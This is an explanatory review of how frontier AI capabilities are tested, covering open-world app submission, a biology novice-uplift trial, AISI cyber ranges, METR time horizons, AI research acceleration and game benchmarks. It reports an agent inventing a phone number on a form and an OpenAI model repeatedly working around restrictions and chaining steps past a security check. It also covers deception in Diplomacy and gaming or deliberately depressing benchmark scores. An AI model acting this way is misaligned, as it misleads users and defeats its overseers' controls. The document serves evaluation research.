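Long interactive tests measure whether a model can both describe a plan and carry it out. They also show whether it detects its mistakes and keeps track of its goal over hundreds of steps.

If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected error makes it fail, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 37% of its runs. A second model with the same accuracy that also catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, and will finish about 90%. A question set that allows one attempt per question would give the two models the same score.

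Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, arrange methods of testing in five levels:

1. Single questions with single answers.
2. Open-ended chat.
3. Agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to do a task and the tester scores only the outcome. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software, is an example.
4. Agent benchmarks whose testers also analyse the traces.
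5. Open-world evaluations, which give a model one or a few very long tasks, usually in a real setting, and rely on people studying closely what it did.

The levels overlap. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, to be graded by experts, which makes it resemble an open-world evaluation, but people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model. Most cyber ranges would fall at the third or fourth level, depending on whether anyone reads the traces.

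Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. Scores can be too high because a developer can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, and because such tasks leave out the complications of real work. Scores can also be too low because testers who run hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend much on each, and because a website's rate limit or a CAPTCHA may stop a model from finishing a task it could otherwise have done.

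A test that may overstate or understate a capability makes it harder to rule that capability in or out, respectively. An open-world test addresses both problems because the task is real and a person can step in to clear an irrelevant obstacle. The need for such tests has grown as models saturate the easier ones. Kapoor and colleagues note Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

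To try out the approach, they had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a harness called OpenClaw, build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the coding easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, privacy policies, compliance forms and a review process it didn't control.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules, the experimenters' approval step or a crash in the harness. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of login details it had already been given.

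The experiment cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and the other $975 on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The experimenters had set the harness to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30, which greatly increased the bill. Partway through, the agent reorganised the checks without prompting and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setup took another eight hours of human work and $50.

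The traces showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

This one success shows that a model available in early 2026 could do the task. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, in case people began submitting apps in bulk. But one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. It also doesn't show what an agent would do if Apple rejected the app, because Apple raised no serious objections. A failure would have been even harder to interpret, since a single run can go wrong for many reasons. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world tests are hard to reproduce and poor at ranking models, and they propose rules for reporting them.

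Dangerous capabilities are also harder to test because nobody can responsibly let a model attack a real hospital. The tester has to use a safer substitute and show that results on it carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before anyone extends its results to the dangerous one. That is a low threshold for a release decision, because most of the variation could remain unexplained.

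### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Biology has an unusually direct check on whether high benchmark scores mean a model is useful in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In the trial, 77 participants had AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

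The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the researchers had chosen the models for their strong performance on biology benchmarks, and the models' safety classifiers were switched off. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

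The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI help made success less likely.

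So passing the benchmarks did not establish that the models would help novices much. But the trial didn't rule out a moderate effect, because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Whether this result is reassuring depends on the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing a trial around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and use a fivefold uplift as their example. The trial's 95% confidence interval for uplift in completing the core tasks was 0.24 to 2.62, which is fairly good evidence against a fivefold effect among novices like these. If a developer considered a doubling dangerous, the trial would be inconclusive. A threshold that uses a phrase like "significantly helps"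 doesn't specify how large an effect counts.

The trial was also easier for participants than a real attempt would be, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But a better-trained user might have got more help from the same models, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The models' age matters even more. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August 2025, towards the end of the trial. By November 2026 even the newest of these was more than a year old. The trial is good evidence about the gap between benchmarks and practice, but a developer can't use it to rule out the capability in a current model.

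### Problems that appeared only over long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different gap between tests and use. When some OpenAI staff began working in 2026 with a model designed to run on its own for very long periods, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way round after about an hour. In another case, it took a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable but together got past a security check.

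OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. When OpenAI recreated the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account, and several weeks is a short time to look for rare failures.

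These failures concern the model's behaviour more than its capabilities, so they don't directly show that OpenAI had misjudged a capability threshold. But the two are connected, because a test that stopped after ten minutes would have missed the model's ability to get round that restriction, and a developer might have concluded that it couldn't. Longer tests would help, but OpenAI knew what to put in its new ones only because it had watched the model at work. OpenAI concludes that testing before release must be combined with limited, closely monitored use.

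### Matching the test to the purpose

A developer can start with question sets, which are cheaper, and stop there if the model clearly fails at something needed to cause the harm. As models improve, that will happen less often, and developers will have to rely more on long interactive tests.

| Purpose | Most suitable test | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: deciding which models need closer study | Static benchmarks, with perplexity as an extra signal | Cheap enough to repeat throughout training | Saturated benchmarks flag every model, and perplexity misses gains from later training |
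| Ruling out a capability | A static benchmark of a skill the harm requires, for as long as weak models still fail it; after that, repeated long tests | Without a required skill, the model can't complete the chain | The model may have underperformed, or an attacker may have a way round the step |
| Ruling in a capability | A long interactive test, or a trial with people if the danger is that the model helps them | The model, or the person using it, has to carry out the steps | The substitute task may be easier than the real one |
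| Early warning | Open-world evaluations and closely monitored limited use | They can reveal abilities and problems that nobody thought to test for | One success gives no success rate, and one failure gives little reassurance |

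## Building a test close to the harm: network attacks and research tasks

To show that a model has a dangerous capability, a tester needs a task that is safe to run, possible to grade, and close enough to the feared act that success is evidence of the capability. Evaluators have made the most progress with two kinds of task. Cyber ranges stand in for attacks on real organisations, and timed software and research tasks for the work a model would have to do to automate AI research. Both need a human baseline, a measure of how people do on the same task, because without one the tester can't say how hard the task is.

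### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as an imitation of a company network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model being tested starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move between machines.

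AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. An estimate is a weaker baseline than a measured time, but paying several experts to work through a 20-hour attack would be expensive.

The Last Ones range covers most of the steps in Meta's network scenario but skips the first one, getting into the network. A model that finishes the range has therefore carried out most of an attack but hasn't shown that it could have broken in.

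*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI scores a run. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and a model gets credit for the share of steps it completes, even if it never reaches the database. The model doesn't see this score. The only feedback it gets from the harness is whether it has finished, so it has to judge its own progress, as a real attacker would. A run can use up to 100 million tokens.

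Partial credit lets a developer see progress before a model completes a full attack. With pass-or-fail scoring, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero, and the first success would have come as a surprise. But the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them isn't necessarily halfway to completing an attack.

AISI published the main results in two posts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers tests from April 2026, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The second post also reports on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems.

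| Model | Reported | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 runs | 16 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | 22 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs | Not stated | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | Not stated | No |

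Three of the ten runs of the first Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 ((220 − 96) / 7), only a little further than Opus 4.6 got. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete runs, and a developer watching only the average could have missed how large the change was.

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of its 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and it also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before. Ten runs per version are too few to tell how much of the difference was luck, though the Cooling Tower result makes luck alone a less likely explanation. A developer that tests an early version of a model and releases a later one can't assume that the results still hold, even if both versions have the same name.

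In July AISI reported on two models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many attackers could afford ten attempts at these prices. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is about 3%.

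As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no later post devoted to The Last Ones. It did list a joint assessment with CAISI, its American counterpart, that found Kimi K3, another downloadable model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. AISI's September post on GPT-6 Astra was about whether the model attacks targets that nobody told it to attack.

### What the range leaves out

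Unlike real company networks, The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that the first Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A model could complete the Last Ones range every time and still fall short of OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds. OpenAI's High level covers attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Meta's threshold covers attacks on a fully patched network.

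Failure is more informative than success because the range is easier than those targets. If a model with a good harness and plenty of attempts can't get through an undefended network, it is unlikely to get through a defended one. As long as models failed The Last Ones, developers could use it to help rule out the higher thresholds. For a model that finishes it in six runs out of ten, the developer needs a harder range to make that argument.

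RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and warns that tests on passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy. AISI planned to add monitoring of individual machines and real-time responses to attacks. It has since compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Adding defenders will make the test more realistic, but the result will also depend on how good the defenders are, because a model that gets past a slow security team might not get past a fast one.

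It is harder to establish why a model fails. The first Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. Similarly, AISI notes that theскores alone don't show whether the models that stalled on The Last Ones lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of what they were doing in a long task. The difference matters for a threshold because an attacker could fix the second problem by giving the model a little guidance.

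AISI also has a suite of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, and comparing the two kinds of test suggests how much chaining matters. Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. On The Last Ones, the newer version of the model still failed four runs in ten, with up to 40 times as many tokens. The networks may also contain harder steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining. But a developer who had tested only the separate skills would probably have expected a better result than AISI got.

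Ranges have a clear advantage over real-world tests because a tester can set up the same closed network for each new model and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open-world test usually involves the internet, where a model may find the solution to its task and where more information becomes available every year.

### Timing people, running the model and fitting a curve

A range shows one attack in detail. METR's time horizon instead combines results from many unrelated tasks into a single number, which is easier to track across models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

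METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to complete tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five.

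To test the model, METR first tries out harnesses on a small practice set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, since those can inflate the horizon. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR now has, for each task, a human time and a rate of success. Success generally falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to describe how quickly:

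*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*. The 50% horizon is *h*, and the slope *b* controls how fast success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half. The logarithms have base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty.

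Claude Opus 4.5 provides a worked example, though its figures are now historical because they come from METR's original suite. Its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope has to satisfy:

*b* × log₂(289 / 27) = ln 4

The logarithm on the left is about 3.42 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so *b* is about 0.4. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, log₂(289 / 480) is about −0.73. Multiplying by *b* gives about −0.30, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + *e*^0.30), or about 43%.

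The model's predicted success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. Its 50% horizon was just under five hours, and its predicted success at eight hours was only slightly below 50%, yet it would fail one in five tasks that take people 27 minutes. The horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Someone reading only the 50% horizon would have thought that agents could manage tasks ten times longer.

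The same curve gives absurd values at the extremes. It puts Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds and its 5% horizon at more than 700 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 5% figure, which would matter for a persistent attacker, is no more reliable, because it is far beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

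The formula also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. An evaluator who assumed that the model had a 50% chance on every task would expect at least one of ten attempts to succeed almost every time, but the model would fail all ten on about a third of the tasks.

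### How far to trust the human times

The horizon can only be as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

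METR also averages only the successful human attempts. If three people try a task and two give up, the recorded time is that of the one who finished, and the task looks easier than it was. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%, so the ordinary method understates the model's horizon in this respect.

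The same analysis considered what would happen if METR had by chance hired unusually fast or slow people throughout. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Such an error therefore matters little for estimating how fast models are improving, but much more for a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

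Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Current models have horizons well above 30 minutes, so METR's assumption is more reasonable for them than it was for older models, at least up to the length of the longest tasks.

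### Why METR stops at 16 hours

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model usually completes even the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much more it could do.

METR has few long tasks for finding that point. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described a revised suite in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 that take at least eight hours instead of 14. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the new suite was already nearly saturated as well.

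In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were "unstable and less meaningful". According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, it was the first model to land in that range. METR could still tell if a new model was much more capable than the others, but it couldn't put a precise number on the difference.

Reliable human completion times are scarcest for the longest tasks, because few people will spend two or three working days on a test and some of those who try will fail. When a task has no reliable time, METR uses experts' estimates or the time its staff took while checking the task. The position of the curve at the top end may therefore depend on a few tasks whose lengths are rough estimates.

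AISI has run into the same limit in cybersecurity. It calculates a time horizon at 80% success from its short hacking tasks, and only six of these take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five, even though AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The token cap suits AISI's purpose, which is to track the trend under the same rules for every model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, close to its estimate of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon for software. The two newer models then did considerably better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. But a developer trying to rule out a capability can't use a horizon that the tester has deliberately lowered, because a real attacker will use as many tokens as the attack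 is worth.

METR released a longer suite on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds tasks METR thinks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks let the suite measure longer horizons, but they don't solve the problem of human completion times, and models may reach the new limit quickly. If the horizon doubles every four months, making the tasks eight times as long keeps the suite useful for only one more year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published with the update, describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

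### Measuring automated AI research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but much of research is deciding what is worth doing. The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

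These results matter for a threshold about replacing a company's researchers, since designing tests is part of METR's own work. If the best models can't produce one useful design, they probably can't yet replace people who design tests for a living. But the judges were METR employees, whose idea of a useful test may differ from a developer's, which weakens the result. Judgement tasks are also slow to grade, so a developer can't repeat them hundreds of times.

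Developers have their own tests. In one that Anthropic uses, the model gets the code for training a small language model and is scored on how much faster it can make the code run without spoiling the result. This is closer to the behavior of concern than a question set is, because AI companies want faster training code. The score also saturates more slowly than a pass mark, because there is nearly always some speed left to gain.

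But a large speed-up on one task doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend a tenth of their time on this kind of work. If a model did it instantly, the other nine-tenths would take as long as before, and the researchers' output would rise by only about 11%. To connect the score with a threshold, Anthropic would need to know how much of its research consists of similar tasks and whether the model is equally good at the rest.

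Another approach is to measure what the model does in the company's daily work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Real work can't saturate as a test can, and measuring it directly avoids having to argue that a test resembles it. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and the result depends heavily on what counts as leading.

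METR's review of Anthropic that autumn gives some reason for caution about the 26% figure. The reviewers had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic told them that its research still advanced mainly through people working with AI help, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. Both accounts can be true, because leading a piece of work under supervision isn't the same as doing it alone, so 26% isn't the share of research already automated.

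The reviewers also examined a more direct measure of acceleration, which tracks how fast Anthropic's models improve on a collection of benchmarks. Since October 2025 the models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 for released models only. The figure rose when METR added unreleased models, so outsiders who can test only public models may underestimate the pace.

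Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which lies well inside that interval, so this measure can't show which side of the threshold the company is on. METR's overall range was even wider, from 1.3 to 3, and the reviewers warned that benchmarks made of easily checked tasks might exaggerate real progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the review and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version, so outsiders can't determine whether it has.

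Asking staff is quicker but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's horizons suggest. At 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's own research partly supports him, as it found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when the work only has to pass an automatic check.

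Naam seems right that a horizon of 16 hours on tidy tasks doesn't mean that a model can do two days of an engineer's work. But the internal data may not give the true figure either. Employees choose which tasks to hand to a model, and they may keep the long ones for themselves or step in before it can recover from a mistake. A measure of typical use may also be too low for a safety decision, because the danger depends on what a model can do when someone works hard to get the most out of it.

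### Could a time horizon be a threshold?

A time horizon is attractive as a threshold because outsiders can check it, it applies to models that don't exist yet, and most people have some idea of what a week's work is. A developer can also combine it with a doubling time to work out a safety margin, as in the earlier example of a 40-hour danger level.

None of the frameworks compared earlier sets a threshold with both a task length and a success rate. The closest are Microsoft's, which specifies tasks of several days, and Meta's, which specifies a month or more of work by expert teams. Assuming eight-hour working days, several days is at least 24 hours, and a month is about 170 hours for each team member. Both exceed the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably when Mythos Preview reached that limit. So even if Microsoft and Meta had added a success rate, no one could have used the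 suite to say with confidence how close a model was to either threshold.

A safety margin helps a little, since METR could measure all three triggers in that 40-hour example (5, 10 and 14 hours). But Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours by May 2026, so a developer with any of these triggers would have had to act by then.

Measurement error makes the trigger harder to apply. METR (2026) estimates that its horizon measurements could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for models near the limit of the suite. To be fairly sure that a model's true horizon is below 14 hours, the developer would need to measure it at 7 hours or less. Because horizons double about every four months, this precaution alone could bring the trigger forward by about four months.

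The developer would also have to specify what kind of work the number applies to. METR has found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to roughly 10 to 24 minutes on those tasks. The developer couldn't use a software horizon to decide how dangerous a model was in a biology laboratory, or even in a network where important controls appear only on a screen.

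A company's choice of training data can also distort its model's score on a public suite. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* observes that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range and had made their topics public. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A company trying to stay under a threshold could instead leave those skills out of training, and the horizon would then understate what the model could do elsewhere.

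For these reasons, a time horizon works better as a trigger for closer testing than as the threshold itself. A developer might promise to run its full set of cyber ranges whenever the cyber horizon doubles, or whenever a model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite. The second rule would still work after the suite saturates, when nobody can calculate the horizon any more. The threshold could then still describe the harm, such as breaking into a defended network, and the developer could build a range to match it. For automated research, the developer could test models on projects its own researchers had recently finished, with their real working times as the baseline. Unlike METR's baselines, those times would include work by people who already knew the code.

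## Using strategy games and simulated businesses as tests

Strategy games and simulated businesses test abilities that a technical task may never require, such as planning against a rival who is also planning. Unlike cyber ranges and research tasks, they don't imitate work that could lead directly to harm.

Games have several features that testers want. Players usually can't see the whole position, so a model has to work out what information it is missing and look for it. Rivals respond to its moves, and a bad decision may not harm its position until a hundred turns later. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade an answer. Testers can also start each run from a new position, which a model can't have memorised even if it has read strategy guides for the game.

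A developer who wants to base a threshold on a game has to explain why doing well at it means that a model is dangerous. Games involve hidden information, opponents and delayed consequences, as real attacks and fraud do, but so does ordinary work such as running a bakery.

### CivBench: a full game of Civilization VI

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Civilization VI, a commercial game in which each player develops a civilisation. A game can last 300 turns or more, and players can win in six ways, including conquest, spreading a religion and completing a space programme. The model plays against the game's built-in computer opponents.

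The model plays through 76 tools, which let it move a unit, choose what to research, propose a trade or look something up. It gets the results as text and never sees the screen. Ordinary code generates that text without a second language model, so the same query in the same position always returns the same answer.

In CivBench, a model receives information about the game only when it calls a tool to get it, whereas a person playing Civilization sees the map, scores and warnings without trying. A rival could be a few turns from victory, and the model would get no sign of it unless it called the tool that reports each player's progress. Evaluators can therefore use the traces to distinguish a model that misjudged a threat from one that never checked for it.

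Every model gets the same playbook, more than 200 lines of advice that the researchers refined over ten games. The advice includes checking progress towards victory every 20 turns and keeping a diary that includes concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. The researchers used the playbook partly to get usable runs, because only 4 of 19 early development runs had reached a natural end.

CivBench has three scenarios. Ground Control is an ordinary game at moderate difficulty, Snowflake allows only a military victory on a map shaped like a six-armed snowflake, and Cry Havoc puts the model at a severe disadvantage from the start. The researchers left Cry Havoc out of their results. They accepted a run only if it used the fixed versions of the scenario, playbook and harness, reached a proper end and left complete logs. Of the 23 accepted runs, all from April 2026, 19 were on Ground Control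 and four on Snowflake.

| Model | Accepted runs | Victories | Defeats with no victory check in the last 20 turns | Score for carrying out plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not reported |

The models won only three games, all on Ground Control and all through the space programme, which is too few to rank the models. If they were equally good, their wins would be split at least this unevenly about half the time (*p* = 0.53). Final scores didn't separate the models either, because each model's scores varied about as much from game to game as they did between models. Of 13 measures the researchers tried, the most promising was how much of the map a model had explored by turn 100.

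The 23 accepted runs couldn't show which model plays best. Running more games would help, but each one takes two to eight hours and costs between $31 and $229 in model fees. At those prices, the 23 runs cost between about $700 and $5,300 in total.

Andrews and colleagues therefore looked at how the models played. Their first measure, the proactive monitoring rate, is the share of a model's tool calls that check the wider strategic situation:

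monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except housekeeping such as ending a turn

The rate was between 0.96% and 2.13% for every model family. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, since most of the work in Civilization is moving units and managing cities. It is more telling that the models checked progress towards victory only once every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook recommended every 20. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model didn't check at all in the last 20 turns. The researchers note that they haven't shown that checking would have saved any of these games.

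The other measure, which they call the reflection-action gap, scores how well a model carries out the plans in its own diary. A plan such as "found second city" earns full credit if the model does it within ten turns and half credit if it does part of it:

score = (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) / all plans

Partly completed plans earned half credit, so a model that made ten plans, completed five and partly completed two would score 60%. The models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%, which can be higher than the share of plans they fully completed. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the combined score only from 57.7% to 63.4%, so delays don't explain most of the shortfall.

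This measure has more weaknesses than the monitoring rate. It covers 142 plans from 27 diary entries, which the researchers chose to cover different stages of the game rather than at random. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each plan had been carried out, although a researcher who checked 100 of these judgments agreed with 92. The score also doesn't distinguish between forgetting a plan and sensibly changing it when a neighbour attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score but two of the three victories, so it isn't clear that following plans more faithfully helps a model win.

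Andrews and colleagues interpret both patterns as failures to follow guidance rather than a lack of ability. A defeat at CivBench is weak evidence that a model cannot play well, since a user could write a few lines of code to run the victory check every 20 turns and show the model the result.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had no simple scripted player using the same tools to compare the models with. The playbook makes it hard to tell a model's own strategy from the human advice it received. The researchers describe the 23 games as a pilot, which seems right. CivBench is currently more useful for finding out how a model fails than for measuring how capable it is.

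### Running a business, negotiating and bluffing

In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is its net worth at the end. Each decision is easy, so the difficulty is making sensible decisions for a very long time. The better models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. A model might misread a delivery date, conclude that the business was failing and never recover.

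A simulated business is closer than Civilization to something developers worry about, because a model operating outside anyone's control would need money. But testers who look only at average profit could miss the collapses, which matter in judging how long a model could operate alone.

Diplomacy tests negotiation. Seven players each control a European great power before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to get far, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. In 2022, Meta's system CICERO played anonymously against people in an online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says research on language models in Diplomacy has found both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

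Unlike CivBench, Diplomacy has a large supply of human players for comparison. But Meta built CICERO for this one game, joining a language model to a separate planning system. Its success showed that a machine could negotiate with people at a high level under the game's rules, but didn't show that the same system could handle other negotiations, such as one over a ransom.

Hidden-role games test bluffing more directly. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, players receive secret roles, and some then secretly swap other players' cards, so a player may no longer know which side they are on. The group then talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers win if they catch a werewolf, so the werewolves have to lie convincingly.

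In an informal experiment with models from around early 2026, five players in a game of Werewolf talked in a group chat for five rounds before voting. When GPT-5-mini played every role, werewolves announced their role and the other players failed to act on it. Gemini 3 Flash played more sensibly. Replacing its werewolves with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 did not significantly change how often the werewolves won.

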